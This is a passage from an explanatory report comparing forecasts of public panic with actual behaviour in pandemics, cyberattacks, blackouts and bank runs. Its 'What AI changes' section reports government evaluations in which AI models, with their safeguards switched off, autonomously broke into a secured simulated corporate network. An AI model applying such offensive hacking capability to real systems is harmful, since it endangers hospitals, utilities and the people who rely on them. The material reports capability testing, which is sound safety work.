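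Denmark and Sweden offer a similar comparison. Denmark closed much of its economy in March 2020, while Sweden left most of its economy open. Adam Sheridan and colleagues (2020) found from bank records that spending fell by about 25 per cent in Sweden and by only 4 percentage points more in Denmark. Orders may matter most for the people least inclined to stay in, so neither comparison shows that they were useless. In Britain, Christopher Jarvis and colleagues (2020) surveyed adults in the first days of lockdown and found that they met 2.8 people a day on average, compared with 10.8 in a survey from 2005–06.

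People did tire of demanding habits in the months that followed, as Whitty and Vallance had predicted, but more slowly than they expected. Liam Wright, Andrew Steptoe and Daisy Fancourt followed about 50,000 British adults from April 2020 to February 2021. Most reported high compliance throughout, and about 15 per cent complied noticeably less in the second wave than in the first. *A Worldwide Assessment of Changes in Adherence to COVID-19 Protective Behaviours* (Anna Petherick and colleagues, 2021) found that people in 14 countries kept their distance somewhat less as 2020 went on but wore masks more. People who answer a long-running survey about following rules are probably more dutiful than average, but the phone records avoid this bias and also suggest large, early changes in behaviour.

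Many people did break one rule, the requirement to isolate when they had symptoms. Louise Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence to the Test, Trace, and Isolate System in the UK*, analysed 37 national surveys and found that only about 43 per cent of people with symptoms said they had isolated fully. Those who did not were more often poor, in key jobs or looking after children. Fatigue is an unconvincing explanation, since adherence was low from the start. Workers under bombing had missed shifts mainly when their houses were wrecked, and in 2020 people often failed to isolate because they would lose their wages if they stayed at home.

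Volunteers came forward faster than officials could use them. In March 2020 the English health service asked for 250,000 people to deliver medicines and telephone the isolated, and about 750,000 signed up in less than a week. Many then waited weeks for a task. Hospital staff mostly went to work, contrary to the Dark Winter script. Sickness absence in the English health service peaked at 6.2 per cent in April 2020, the highest rate in records going back to 2009, and Covid-19 caused part of the rise. Smallpox kills about three in ten of those it infects, far more than Covid-19 did, so this attendance does not prove that staff would come to work during a smallpox outbreak.

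Some care homes did break down. In late March 2020 health officials found a handful of staff looking after more than 130 residents at the Résidence Herron, a private home near Montreal. Residents were hungry, dehydrated and lying in soiled beds. Some of the missing workers were afraid, and others were ill or in isolation. In the same month Spanish soldiers who went to disinfect care homes found residents abandoned and some dead in their beds. These homes had low pay and thin staffing before the virus arrived, and those conditions may be better predictors of where services fail than general theories of crowds.

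The forecasters were also right about scapegoats. In Dark Winter, Americans attack people who look Middle Eastern, and in 2020 the FBI's count of hate crimes against Asian Americans rose by more than 70 per cent. Shoppers emptied the shelves of some household goods. Millions of people did flee cities, but the largest flight followed a government order. On 24 March 2020 India announced a national lockdown at four hours' notice, and migrant workers who had lost their jobs and could not pay for food or rent set off for their home villages, many on foot. The government later counted more than 10 million who had returned.

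### Warnings held back to prevent panic

Officials who fear panic have a reason to delay bad news. During exponential growth, the delay does serious harm to people who would have protected themselves had they known. The American phone records show how readily they would have done so, since customers responded to reports of deaths without waiting for an order.

Wuhan is the best-documented case. Palladium reports that a nurse there wrote in January 2020 that hospital managers knew the new disease could pass between people but forbade protective clothing "because it might stir up panic". On 14 January the head of China's National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference to prepare for the most severe challenge since SARS. The public did not learn until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. In the meantime, Wuhan held a banquet for tens of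 thousands of families. The Associated Press, which obtained internal documents, reported that more than 3,000 people caught the virus during those six days. Shengjie Lai and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Nature* that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its controls a week earlier.

Fear of panic was only one motive in Wuhan. Local leaders also wanted to avoid embarrassment during the annual political meetings, and scientists were unsure how easily the virus spread. The nurse's account most clearly links the fear of panic to infections, because staff without protective clothing catch the disease and pass it on.

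Other officials reasoned the same way. Donald Trump, who already knew that the virus was deadlier than flu, told the journalist Bob Woodward that he did not "want to create panic". In New York, the health commissioner, Royal Copeland, announced on 1 October 1918 that the influenza epidemic "had been checked". Five days later the city recorded 2,070 new cases in a day. New York still had one of the lower death rates on the East Coast, partly because Copeland isolated patients and staggered working hours, so false reassurance does less harm when the authorities are also acting to limit the disease.

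### Mental health

Surveys in the spring of 2020 found alarming levels of distress, but most had no earlier measurement of the same people. *Comparison of Mental Health Symptoms Before and During the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Ying Sun and colleagues, 2023), a review in the *British Medical Journal*, included only studies that had one and combined results from 134 groups of people. The figures below give the average change in standard deviations, with the 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets. A positive number means worse symptoms.

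| | General population | Women |
|---|---|---|
| General mental health | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.22) | 0.22 (0.08 to 0.35) |
| Anxiety | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29) |
| Depression | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.24) | 0.22 (0.05 to 0.40) |

A change of 0.12 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Women did worse on every measure, and parents, students, older people and sexual minorities did worse on one or two. Most of the studies came from richer countries, and results varied a good deal between studies.

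These small average changes are roughly consistent with the estimate by Damian Santomauro and colleagues (2021) in *The Lancet* that depression and anxiety disorders each rose by more than a quarter worldwide in 2020. Suppose that one person in ten is above the threshold for depression and that symptoms follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations then raises that share to 12.3 per cent, which is nearly a quarter more cases. Most people's symptoms hardly change, but many people just below the threshold cross it. Santomauro's estimate is less certain than the averages because it relied on a model to fill in the many countries without surveys.

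Suicides did not surge in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Jane Pirkis and colleagues (2021) examined official figures from 21 countries up to July 2020 and found no clear increase in any country and a decrease in 12 countries or regions. In the United States, suicides fell from 47,511 in 2019 to 45,979 in 2020, then rose to 48,183 in 2021. Early figures can mislead, as they did in Japan, where Takanao Tanaka and Shohei Okamoto (2021) found that the monthly suicide rate fell by 14 per cent between February and June 2020 and then rose by 16 per cent between July and October. The later rise was 37 per cent among women and 49 per cent among children and adolescents. In the United States, emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts in early 2021 were about 51 per cent higher than two years before among girls aged 12 to 17, and about 4 per cent higher among boys of the same age.

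The virus's part in this is hard to separate from that of the restrictions, because they arrived together. Japan never had a compulsory lockdown, though it closed its schools, and many women lost their jobs. This suggests income and isolation mattered whatever the law required.

### Lost schooling and the rise in homicide

The players in Dark Winter did not have to think much about what would happen to children once schools closed. Bastian Betthäuser, Anders Bach-Mortensen and Per Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils lost about 35 per cent of a normal school year's learning during the Covid-19 pandemic. Children from poorer families lost more, and losses were larger in mathematics than in reading.

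In this case researchers can separate the effects of the response from those of the disease. *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores* (Rebecca Jack and colleagues, 2023) compared American school districts in the same state and local area, which faced much the same epidemic. The share of pupils passing mathematics tests fell by 12.8 percentage points on average between 2019 and 2021, but districts that taught fully in person lost about 13 points less than those that taught remotely. Sweden kept its primary schools open, and Anna Eva Hallin and colleagues (2022) found no decline in young children's reading there. Most of the loss therefore probably came from closing schools. In 2025 the Education Recovery Scorecard, a project at Harvard and Stanford, reported that the average American pupil was still nearly half a grade behind the 2019 level.

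Susan Hillis and colleagues (2022) estimated that by May 2022 about 10.5 million children worldwide had lost a parent or caregiver in deaths associated with the pandemic. Closing schools may have prevented some of those deaths, a benefit that test scores don't measure.

Crime mostly fell when people stayed at home. Amy Nivette and colleagues (2021) studied 27 cities in 23 countries and found an average drop of 37 per cent, though homicide fell much less. In the United States, homicide rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020, the largest one-year increase on record. Other rich countries had the virus and the restrictions without any such jump, so neither can fully explain the American rise. Americans also bought guns in record numbers that year. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May, mass protests broke out and police in many cities became less active.

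In a Brookings Institution study, Rohit Acharya and Rhett Morris (2024) argue against treating Floyd's murder as the trigger. They found that homicides were already climbing in April and May, and that the rise was concentrated in poor neighbourhoods where many young men had lost work or left school. They attribute much of the rise to the response to the pandemic. Killings were highest in the summer, which fits both explanations, and the data do not cleanly separate them. By 2024 the national homicide rate had returned to about its 2019 level.

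### Trust, protest and vaccines

Damien Bol and colleagues (2021) found that lockdowns in Western Europe slightly increased people's trust in their governments. In England, confidence later fell. On 22 May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven 260 miles across the country during lockdown. *The Cummings Effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell in England straight afterwards, and did not fall in the same way in Scotland or Wales. The virus was the same in all three, so this loss came from the conduct of officials. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also found that reports of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers undermined public confidence.

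Trust in American doctors fell even further. Roy Perlis and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 440,000 adults and found that the share with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5 per cent in April 2020 to 40.1 per cent in January 2024. Gratitude was unusually high in April 2020, so the comparison exaggerates the drop. There is reason to expect such losses to last. *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, by Barry Eichengreen, Orkun Saka and Cevat Giray Aksoy (2024), found that people who lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 trusted their political leaders less for decades afterwards. The data predate Covid-19, so it is not yet known whether people who were that age during the pandemic will follow the same pattern.

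The crowds that gathered during the pandemic were mostly protesting against restrictions. In January 2021 rioters in the Dutch town of Urk burned down a Covid testing centre on the first night of a curfew. In early 2022 lorry drivers and their supporters occupied the centre of Ottawa for three weeks, until the government used emergency powers. In November 2022, after ten people died in a fire in Urumqi, protesters in several Chinese cities blamed lockdown barriers and demanded an end to the controls, which the government dropped within weeks. Planners had prepared for a public too frightened to obey, but these protesters thought their governments were overreacting.

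Behaviour differed most from prediction over vaccines. The Dark Winter players had to ration doses among rioting crowds, but by the summer of 2021 American officials had more doses than takers, and party loyalty was one of the best predictors of who would refuse. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) linked deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registration. Once every adult could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43 per cent higher among Republican voters than among Democratic voters, and the gap was concentrated in counties with low vaccination rates. Their data did not show which of the dead had been vaccinated, so differences in masking or distancing may explain some of the gap, but its timing fits vaccines best.

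The refusal has spread to older vaccines. The share of American children starting school with both doses of measles vaccine fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25, below the roughly 95 per cent needed to prevent outbreaks. In 2025 the United States had more than 2,000 measles cases, the most since 1992.

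## Cyberattacks and infrastructure failures

During the lockdowns of 2020, electricity, telephones and payment systems in rich countries kept working, and people at home depended on them more than usual. A cyber-doom scenario is a hypothetical cyberattack that brings down such infrastructure and, through it, the economy or society. In the usual version, attackers break into the computers that control something essential, such as a power grid, and other systems that depend on it fail in turn, which engineers call a cascading failure. The public then panics, and the economy or public order collapses. Engineers can judge whether the break-in and the cascade are plausible, but whether panic and collapse would follow depends on how people behave.

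### The fifteen-minute war and the "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and Robert Knake published the best-known scenario of a catastrophic cyberattack in *Cyber War* (2010). Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, summarises it as an attack that disrupts or destroys all American infrastructure in a quarter of an hour and kills thousands of people. Friedemann, an energy writer, lists the events in her review of *Cyber War*. Internet routers fail and military networks go down. Refineries burn, chemical plants release chlorine gas, freight trains derail and aircraft collide. The grid collapses, and some generators destroy themselves and could take two years to replace. The public appears only at the end, when cities are three days from running out of food and people who can't get cash have started looting shops.

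In *Book Review*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called these opening scenes "not terribly realistic" and complained that officials and contractors had gained power and money from the fear of cyberwar. But he agreed with many of the book's recommendations, including treaties on cyberwar and regulation to make power companies secure their networks.

Two years later the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, gave the idea official backing. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech to business executives in New York, Panetta (2012) described attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating the water of major cities and shutting down the power grid across much of the country. He said that several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would "paralyze and shock the nation", but he did not explain how the shock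 would lead to paralysis.

Panetta was urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, and a commentator in Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* dismissed the speech as "heated rhetoric". The worst real attack Panetta described was much milder than his scenario. A virus destroyed the data on more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, but the company kept pumping oil.

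### Lawson's comparison with the bomber

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, grants for the sake of argument that hackers could disrupt or destroy infrastructure on a massive scale, but he disputes that this would lead to economic, social or civilisational collapse. He made the same case in a 2013 journal version of *Beyond Cyber-Doom*.

Lawson traces the claim that cyberattacks could cause collapse to air-power theorists such as Liddell Hart and Sherman, who expected a few heavy blows to paralyse an interconnected country. In the Second World War, bombers destroyed more cities than in any earlier war, yet Britain, Germany and Italy all increased their electricity generation. The day after the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima, staff from the city's twelve banks gathered in one branch and began making payments. Lawson concludes that cyberattacks are unlikely to cause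 collapse, since the destruction of whole cities did not.

When New Yorkers coped calmly with several blackouts in the 1930s, the theorists argued that a deliberate attack would have had a different effect. Anyone who believes in cyber-doom can make the same argument about any accidental blackout.

Lawson writes, following other historians, that bombing angered civilians and increased their resolve, but the American surveys in Germany found lower morale in bombed towns than in untouched ones. Germans kept working all the same, which is enough to support his point about collapse. A more serious weakness in his argument is that bombers never cut off power, payments and communications across a whole country at once, as hackers do in Clarke and Knake's scenario. The wartime evidence therefore can't show how people would behave if all three failed for weeks.

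Lawson also worries that officials who expect war and a panicking public will favour centralised, military control. His example is Senator Joseph Lieberman's proposal for an internet "kill switch", which would let the president cut American networks off from the rest of the world during a large cyberattack. Using it would cause some of the disruption the government feared. Lawson favours repairing ageing infrastructure and leaving local people and the companies that run it free to act on their own.

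### Four attacks and a faulty update

The incidents below are among the most disruptive on record. The first four were attacks, and the fifth was an accident.

| Incident | What happened | Scale | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Attackers flooded websites with traffic | Government, banks, media and internet providers | Three weeks, in bursts |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Hackers switched off substations | About 225,000 customers without power | One to six hours |
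| NotPetya, 2017 | Malicious software destroyed data | More than 60 countries; about $10 billion in damage | Days to weeks |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Criminals locked a payment company's computers for ransom | A firm handling 15 billion medical transactions a year | Weeks for most services, about nine months for all |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A security company sent out a faulty update | About 8.5 million computers | Hours to about ten days |

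In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and riots followed in which one person died, 40 were injured and 300 were arrested, according to RSIS's *The First information War?* (2007). The main cyberattacks came afterwards, so the riots were not a reaction to them. The attackers used up to two million hijacked computers to flood websites with requests until the sites crashed.

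On 10 May 2007 Estonia's largest bank closed its online service for more than an hour and lost about $1 million, according to CCDCOE's *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*. Several banks at times could not move money or serve shop terminals, EBSCO reports. Hillar Aarelaid, who ran the national computer emergency team, told eWeek that what mattered was "gas, milk and bread", because Estonians relied on online banking to buy them.

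The speaker of Estonia's parliament compared the 2007 cyberattacks on the country to a nuclear explosion. But NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia* found no widespread loss of trust in the government, which it attributes to a quick response and foreign help. Its estimate that the attacks cost billions of euros is hard to believe, since Estonia's economy produced about €16 billion that year. According to Estonian World's *Turning around the 2007 cyber attack*, the government's openness about the attacks saved it from having to invent explanations and built trust in its online services.

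The attack on Ukraine's grid is the closest real case to Panetta's scenario. On 23 December 2015 hackers took over operators' computers at three regional electricity companies and opened the circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They also flooded a call centre with calls to stop customers reporting the outage. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and there were no reports of panic. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and NotPetya. Russian missiles have since done far more damage to Ukraine's grid than the hackers.

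NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's data until someone pays, but it offered no way to recover the data. In Ukraine it disabled banks, ministries and hospital computers, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to spend ten days reinstalling about 45,000 computers. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, Maersk recovered a vital directory of its network only because a power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana. Maersk's staff took bookings by telephone and WhatsApp, and the volume of goods shipped fell by only about 20 per cent.

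A cascade did occur in this case, in the form of late deliveries and lost profits. Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva (2023) found that losses among the customers of the affected companies amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

After the attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024, American pharmacies could not check patients' insurance and doctors could not bill for their work. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, and 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care. In an American Medical Association survey, 55 per cent of practices had used their owners' personal money to cover costs. Staff improvised and patients waited or paid cash, so the harm was mostly to people's finances and care.

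CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the affected machines by hand. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and emergency telephone lines failed in several American states. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues (2025) detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. Travellers slept in airports and complained. The outage is useful evidence of how people might react to a large attack because the same fault hit organisations all over the world within about an hour, although people who know a company made a mistake may be less frightened than people under attack.

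None of these incidents caused mass panic. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did set off a run on petrol, as drivers hurried to fill up before supplies ran out.

Cyberattacks can kill. In *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, edited by Perkovich and Levite (2017), three American specialists wrote that "no one has ever been killed by a cyber capability". Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay (2023) compared American hospitals hit by ransomware with others and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 older patients from 2016 to 2021. Nobody could have identified these deaths on the day of an attack, because they appeared only as a higher death rate among patients already in hospital.

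### Who dies in a blackout

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada for up to two days, and longer in parts of Ontario. Many at first suspected terrorism. In New York City, ordinary people began directing traffic within minutes, and a sociologist who walked the streets found no rise in crime or antisocial behaviour. This is some evidence against the objection that people stay calm only when they know a failure is accidental.

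Lawson wrote that few if any deaths resulted, and cited a count of at most eleven for the whole blackout. That figure includes only deaths attributed to the loss of power. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) instead compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the number expected for the season and weather. Deaths were 28 per cent higher than expected, an excess of about 90 in that city alone. Most of the excess deaths were from disease rather than accidents. David Prezant and colleagues (2005) found that failures of home breathing equipment had put the greatest strain on the city's emergency medical services.

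New York had reacted very differently on 13 July 1977, when a blackout began at night during a heatwave and lasted about 25 hours. Order broke down, though people did not panic. Looters and rioters damaged more than 1,600 shops, firefighters dealt with over 1,000 fires, and police arrested nearly 3,800 people. Lawson, quoting the historian David Nye, writes that twentieth-century power cuts did not result in destruction, but he does not discuss 1977.

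The 2003 blackout began in the afternoon, so people had hours of daylight to get home. New York in 1977 was also close to bankruptcy and had high unemployment. Lawson acknowledges elsewhere that communities with economic hardship and ineffective local government cope badly with disasters, and 1977 is a better example than any he gives. Planners trying to predict where a blackout might cause disorder should probably pay more attention to local poverty and policing than to who caused the failure.

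On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at about half past twelve. Many people there, too, suspected a cyberattack, but a Spanish government inquiry found no sign of one and concluded that a voltage surge had caused the collapse. People walked home, directed traffic and gathered round battery radios. Rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers on stranded trains. Engineers had restored almost all power by the next morning, and Spanish officials reported a calm night.

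Press and officials linked at least eight deaths to the Iberian blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Three members of a family in Galicia apparently died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator. Other victims had depended on breathing equipment or died in a fire. Like the count of eleven for the 2003 blackout, this one includes only deaths that somebody linked to the outage, so the true toll is probably higher.

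### What fear of cyberattack does to opinions

Experiments can show how people feel about an attack, but not how they would behave in one. In *Cyberterrorism* (2017), Michael Gross, Daphna Canetti and Dana Vashdi, of the University of Haifa, reported a series of experiments in which they showed Israelis realistic television news reports of fictional attacks. Some participants saw a cyberattack that killed people, some a cyberattack that did not, some a conventional terrorist attack, and others no attack.

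Reports of cyberattacks made people more anxious, even when nobody died, though less so than reports of conventional terrorism. Those who felt most threatened were the most willing to support government surveillance of the internet and military retaliation. In a related experiment, Canetti and colleagues found that levels of the stress hormone cortisol in participants' saliva rose after they were exposed to a cyberattack.

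Ryan Shandler and colleagues (2022) ran similar experiments with 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only attacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and this support came from anger rather than anxiety or a sense of threat. Threat had a larger role in the Haifa study, so researchers have not settled how such attacks change opinions. These studies measured reactions shortly after people watched a news clip, and opinions may return to their earlier levels within days.

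The experiments suggest that a cyberattack is more likely to change what voters will accept than to make them panic. A government that responded with mass surveillance or a military strike on the wrong country could do more lasting harm than the attack.

### What AI changes

The attack that Clarke and Knake described would need a large team of skilled people. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who said 20 people and $1 million would be enough to shut down America. AI makes skilled attacks much cheaper and lets one person attack many targets at once.

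The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability by a "time horizon", the length of the longest task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Later models exceeded the faster trend, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that one of them completed all the institute's existing attack simulations.

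The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was well secured and had no deliberate weaknesses, so the models had to do original security research to get in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

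The models had some advantages that a real attacker would lack. The institute (AISI) had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave them extra access at the start. AISI also notes that its simulations do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The result is therefore strong evidence about networks that nobody watches closely, including those of many small companies, clinics and local utilities, but weaker evidence about a power grid, where engineers can intervene by hand.

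Defenders also have less time to prepare. In the institute's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download and modify were six to ten months behind the best closed models. By 2026 they matched the hacking performance of closed models from four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Defenders use AI too, and *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials in the British government. But an attacker needs only one weakness, and a hospital with old computers may take months to install a fix that AI found in an afternoon.

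### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some of the encryption now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported both messages. Technology companies also called for stronger encryption (*AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data*, Scripps News, 2026), and Anthropic said it had shared its research with the government (*'Do not ignore this'*, ABC News, 2026).

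Many people found the government's encryption warnings confusing. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should switch quickly.

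The two official messages are compatible because an enemy can copy encrypted military secrets today and read them years later. A weakness that poses little immediate danger to shoppers can therefore still be urgent for a defence ministry. The agencies also told the public early, unlike the officials in Wuhan who held back news of the virus. The early coverage described confusion rather than panic, but a few days is too short a time to judge how the public will respond.

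*Lessons from small and highly-digitalised Estonia*, a journal article, examines four Estonian cybersecurity crises, including the discovery in 2017 of a flaw in the national identity cards, which Estonians use to sign documents and vote online. The government announced the flaw that September, weeks before local elections, although no one was known to have exploited it. People went on using their cards despite the warning, and in the October elections nearly 32 per cent of voters voted online, a record at the time. The government later suspended some 760,000 cards until their holders had updated them.

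### Why future attacks could be worse

Future attacks could do more damage than past ones. NATO StratCom COE judged that the attackers in Estonia could have done significantly more harm if they had wanted to. The hackers in Ukraine opened circuit breakers but did not destroy large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace. Ukrainian engineers could also restore power by hand, which may be harder on highly automated grids.

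Knake later described a narrower danger than the fifteen-minute war. In a planning memorandum on the American grid, Knake (2017) wrote that security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker. He cited a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's in which attackers cause a widespread blackout even though they disable only a tenth of the generators they target. Cheap AI attacks could also hit many organisations at once, all of which would depend on the same few specialists for repairs.

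This resembles the air-power theorists' reply that calm during past blackouts proved nothing about the next one, except that AISI's tests provide evidence that attackers are becoming more capable. There is no comparable evidence that the public is becoming more prone to panic, and few people in a dark flat with no running water will think that their last escape route is closing.

No cyberattack has caused a blackout lasting weeks, so *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) uses hurricanes as evidence. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some households waited nearly a year for power. There was no mass panic or general collapse of public order, but researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected died in the six months after the storm. The official death toll had stood at 64 until that estimate. The risk was highest for the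 poor and for older men. The island's population fell by about 4 per cent in a year as people left, which was sensible.

Puerto Rico could rely on crews, fuel and food from the mainland, where the grid still worked. If a whole continent lost power for a month, there might be nobody outside with enough equipment to help. Staff at power, water and hospital services would have to keep working without fuel or wages while their own families ran short of food. Breakdown would be a real possibility even if nobody panicked.

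## Bank runs, petrol queues and empty shelves

After hackers attacked the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, petrol stations ran dry faster than the loss of the pipeline alone could explain, because drivers rushed to fill up. Events like this are the best support for forecasts of public panic, since many people do rush and make the shock much worse. But economists have a model that shows why runs are not panic in the strict sense.

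### A bank with a hundred depositors

The standard model of a bank run comes from Diamond and Dybvig (2000), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, a reprint of a 1983 article that later helped win them a Nobel prize. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, explains the model with a numerical example, and a similar one follows.

A hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank, which makes long-term loans. The loans return 2 for every 1 invested if the bank holds them to the end, but only 1 if it sells them early. Nobody knows at the start whether they will need their money early. The bank promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left at the end. Someone who made the same loans alone would get 1 if they needed the money early and 2 otherwise, so the bank in effect insures people against that risk.

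Suppose 20 people need their money early. The bank owes them 25 and sells loans worth 25. The remaining loans, worth 75, grow to 150, and the 80 people who waited get 1.875 each. That is more than 1.25, so nobody else has a reason to withdraw early. More generally, if *w* people withdraw early, each person who waits gets 2(100 − 1.25*w*)/(100 − *w*).

| People who withdraw early | Loans left | Each person who waits gets |
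|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | 1.875 |
| 40 | 50 | 1.67 |
| 60 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 70 | 12.5 | 0.83 |
| 80 or more | 0 | 0 |

Waiting pays more as long as fewer than 60 people withdraw early. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank can pay only 80 of them and the last 20 get nothing. Someone who expects this and joins the queue at a random place has an 80 per cent chance of getting 1.25, while someone who stays at home is certain to lose everything. The calm outcome and the run are both self-fulfilling, because in each case everyone is responding sensibly to what they expect the others to do. But the depositors receive only 100 in total in a run, compared with 175 in the calm outcome.

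A government guarantee prevents the run. If the government promises at least 1.3 to everyone who waits, waiting pays more than withdrawing, whatever the others do. Only the 20 who need money leave, the bank pays the rest 1.875 from its own loans, and the government pays nothing. The bank could also protect its remaining loans by announcing that it will stop paying after 20 withdrawals. But if 30 people need their money, 10 of them cannot get it.

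A deposit guarantee has to cover enough of people's savings to stop a run. When customers queued outside the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007, deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full. The queues ended after the government guaranteed all the bank's existing deposits.

In the model, a run can start for no reason. But Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* argues that real runs usually start when something casts doubt on a bank's assets. The example can account for this. If people learn that the loans will return only 1.4 instead of 2, waiting pays more only while fewer than 30 people withdraw. If the return falls below about 1.33, withdrawing pays more even when only the 20 people who need their money withdraw. Bad news therefore lowers the number of withdrawals a bank can survive and makes a run more likely, even among people who are thinking clearly.

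Benzinga's *The New York Fed Dug Through 3,000 Bank Runs* (2026) describes a study which found that American bank runs between 1863 and 1934 did economic damage mainly when the banks were already weak.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their cash. It had put much of that cash into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year it had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on the bonds it planned to keep, against equity of about $16 billion.

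Silicon Valley Bank had $175.4 billion in deposits, according to Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). American deposit insurance covered up to $250,000 per customer. An official analysis, summarised in veridelisi's *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, estimated that 94 per cent of the bank's domestic deposits were uninsured and that its top depositors held 39 per cent of the total. The Federal Reserve found in its review of the failure that managers had assumed these concentrated deposits were more stable than they proved to be.

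On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. The next day customers tried to withdraw $42 billion (Weinstein, 2023, *$42 billion in one day*), about 24 per cent of the bank's year-end deposits. Its managers expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, according to MPA's *Fed calls for shakeup of banking rules after SVB failure*. That would have brought the two-day total to about four-fifths of year-end deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

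Phones and social media made bank runs easier. Customers could move millions of dollars without visiting a branch, and investors, including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, advised start-ups to withdraw their money. Anthony Cookson and colleagues (2023) found that banks discussed more on Twitter before the run lost more of their share value during it, after allowing for their bond losses and uninsured deposits. But they measured share prices, which are only a rough guide to withdrawals.

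The technology probably mattered less than who the depositors were. In 1984, long before smartphones, the American bank Continental Illinois lost about 30 per cent of its funding in ten days, because its creditors were large institutions that could move money by wire. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses payments data to identify 22 American banks that suffered runs in March 2023. A small number of large depositors, rather than a mass of frightened households, drove these runs.

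Their study also distinguishes banks' weakness from coordination among depositors. The banks that suffered runs tended to have weak balance sheets, but many equally weak banks had no run. The banks that had runs were disproportionately publicly traded. Every depositor can see a falling share price and knows that the others can see it too. In a 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues add that the withdrawn money went to the largest banks or left the banking system.

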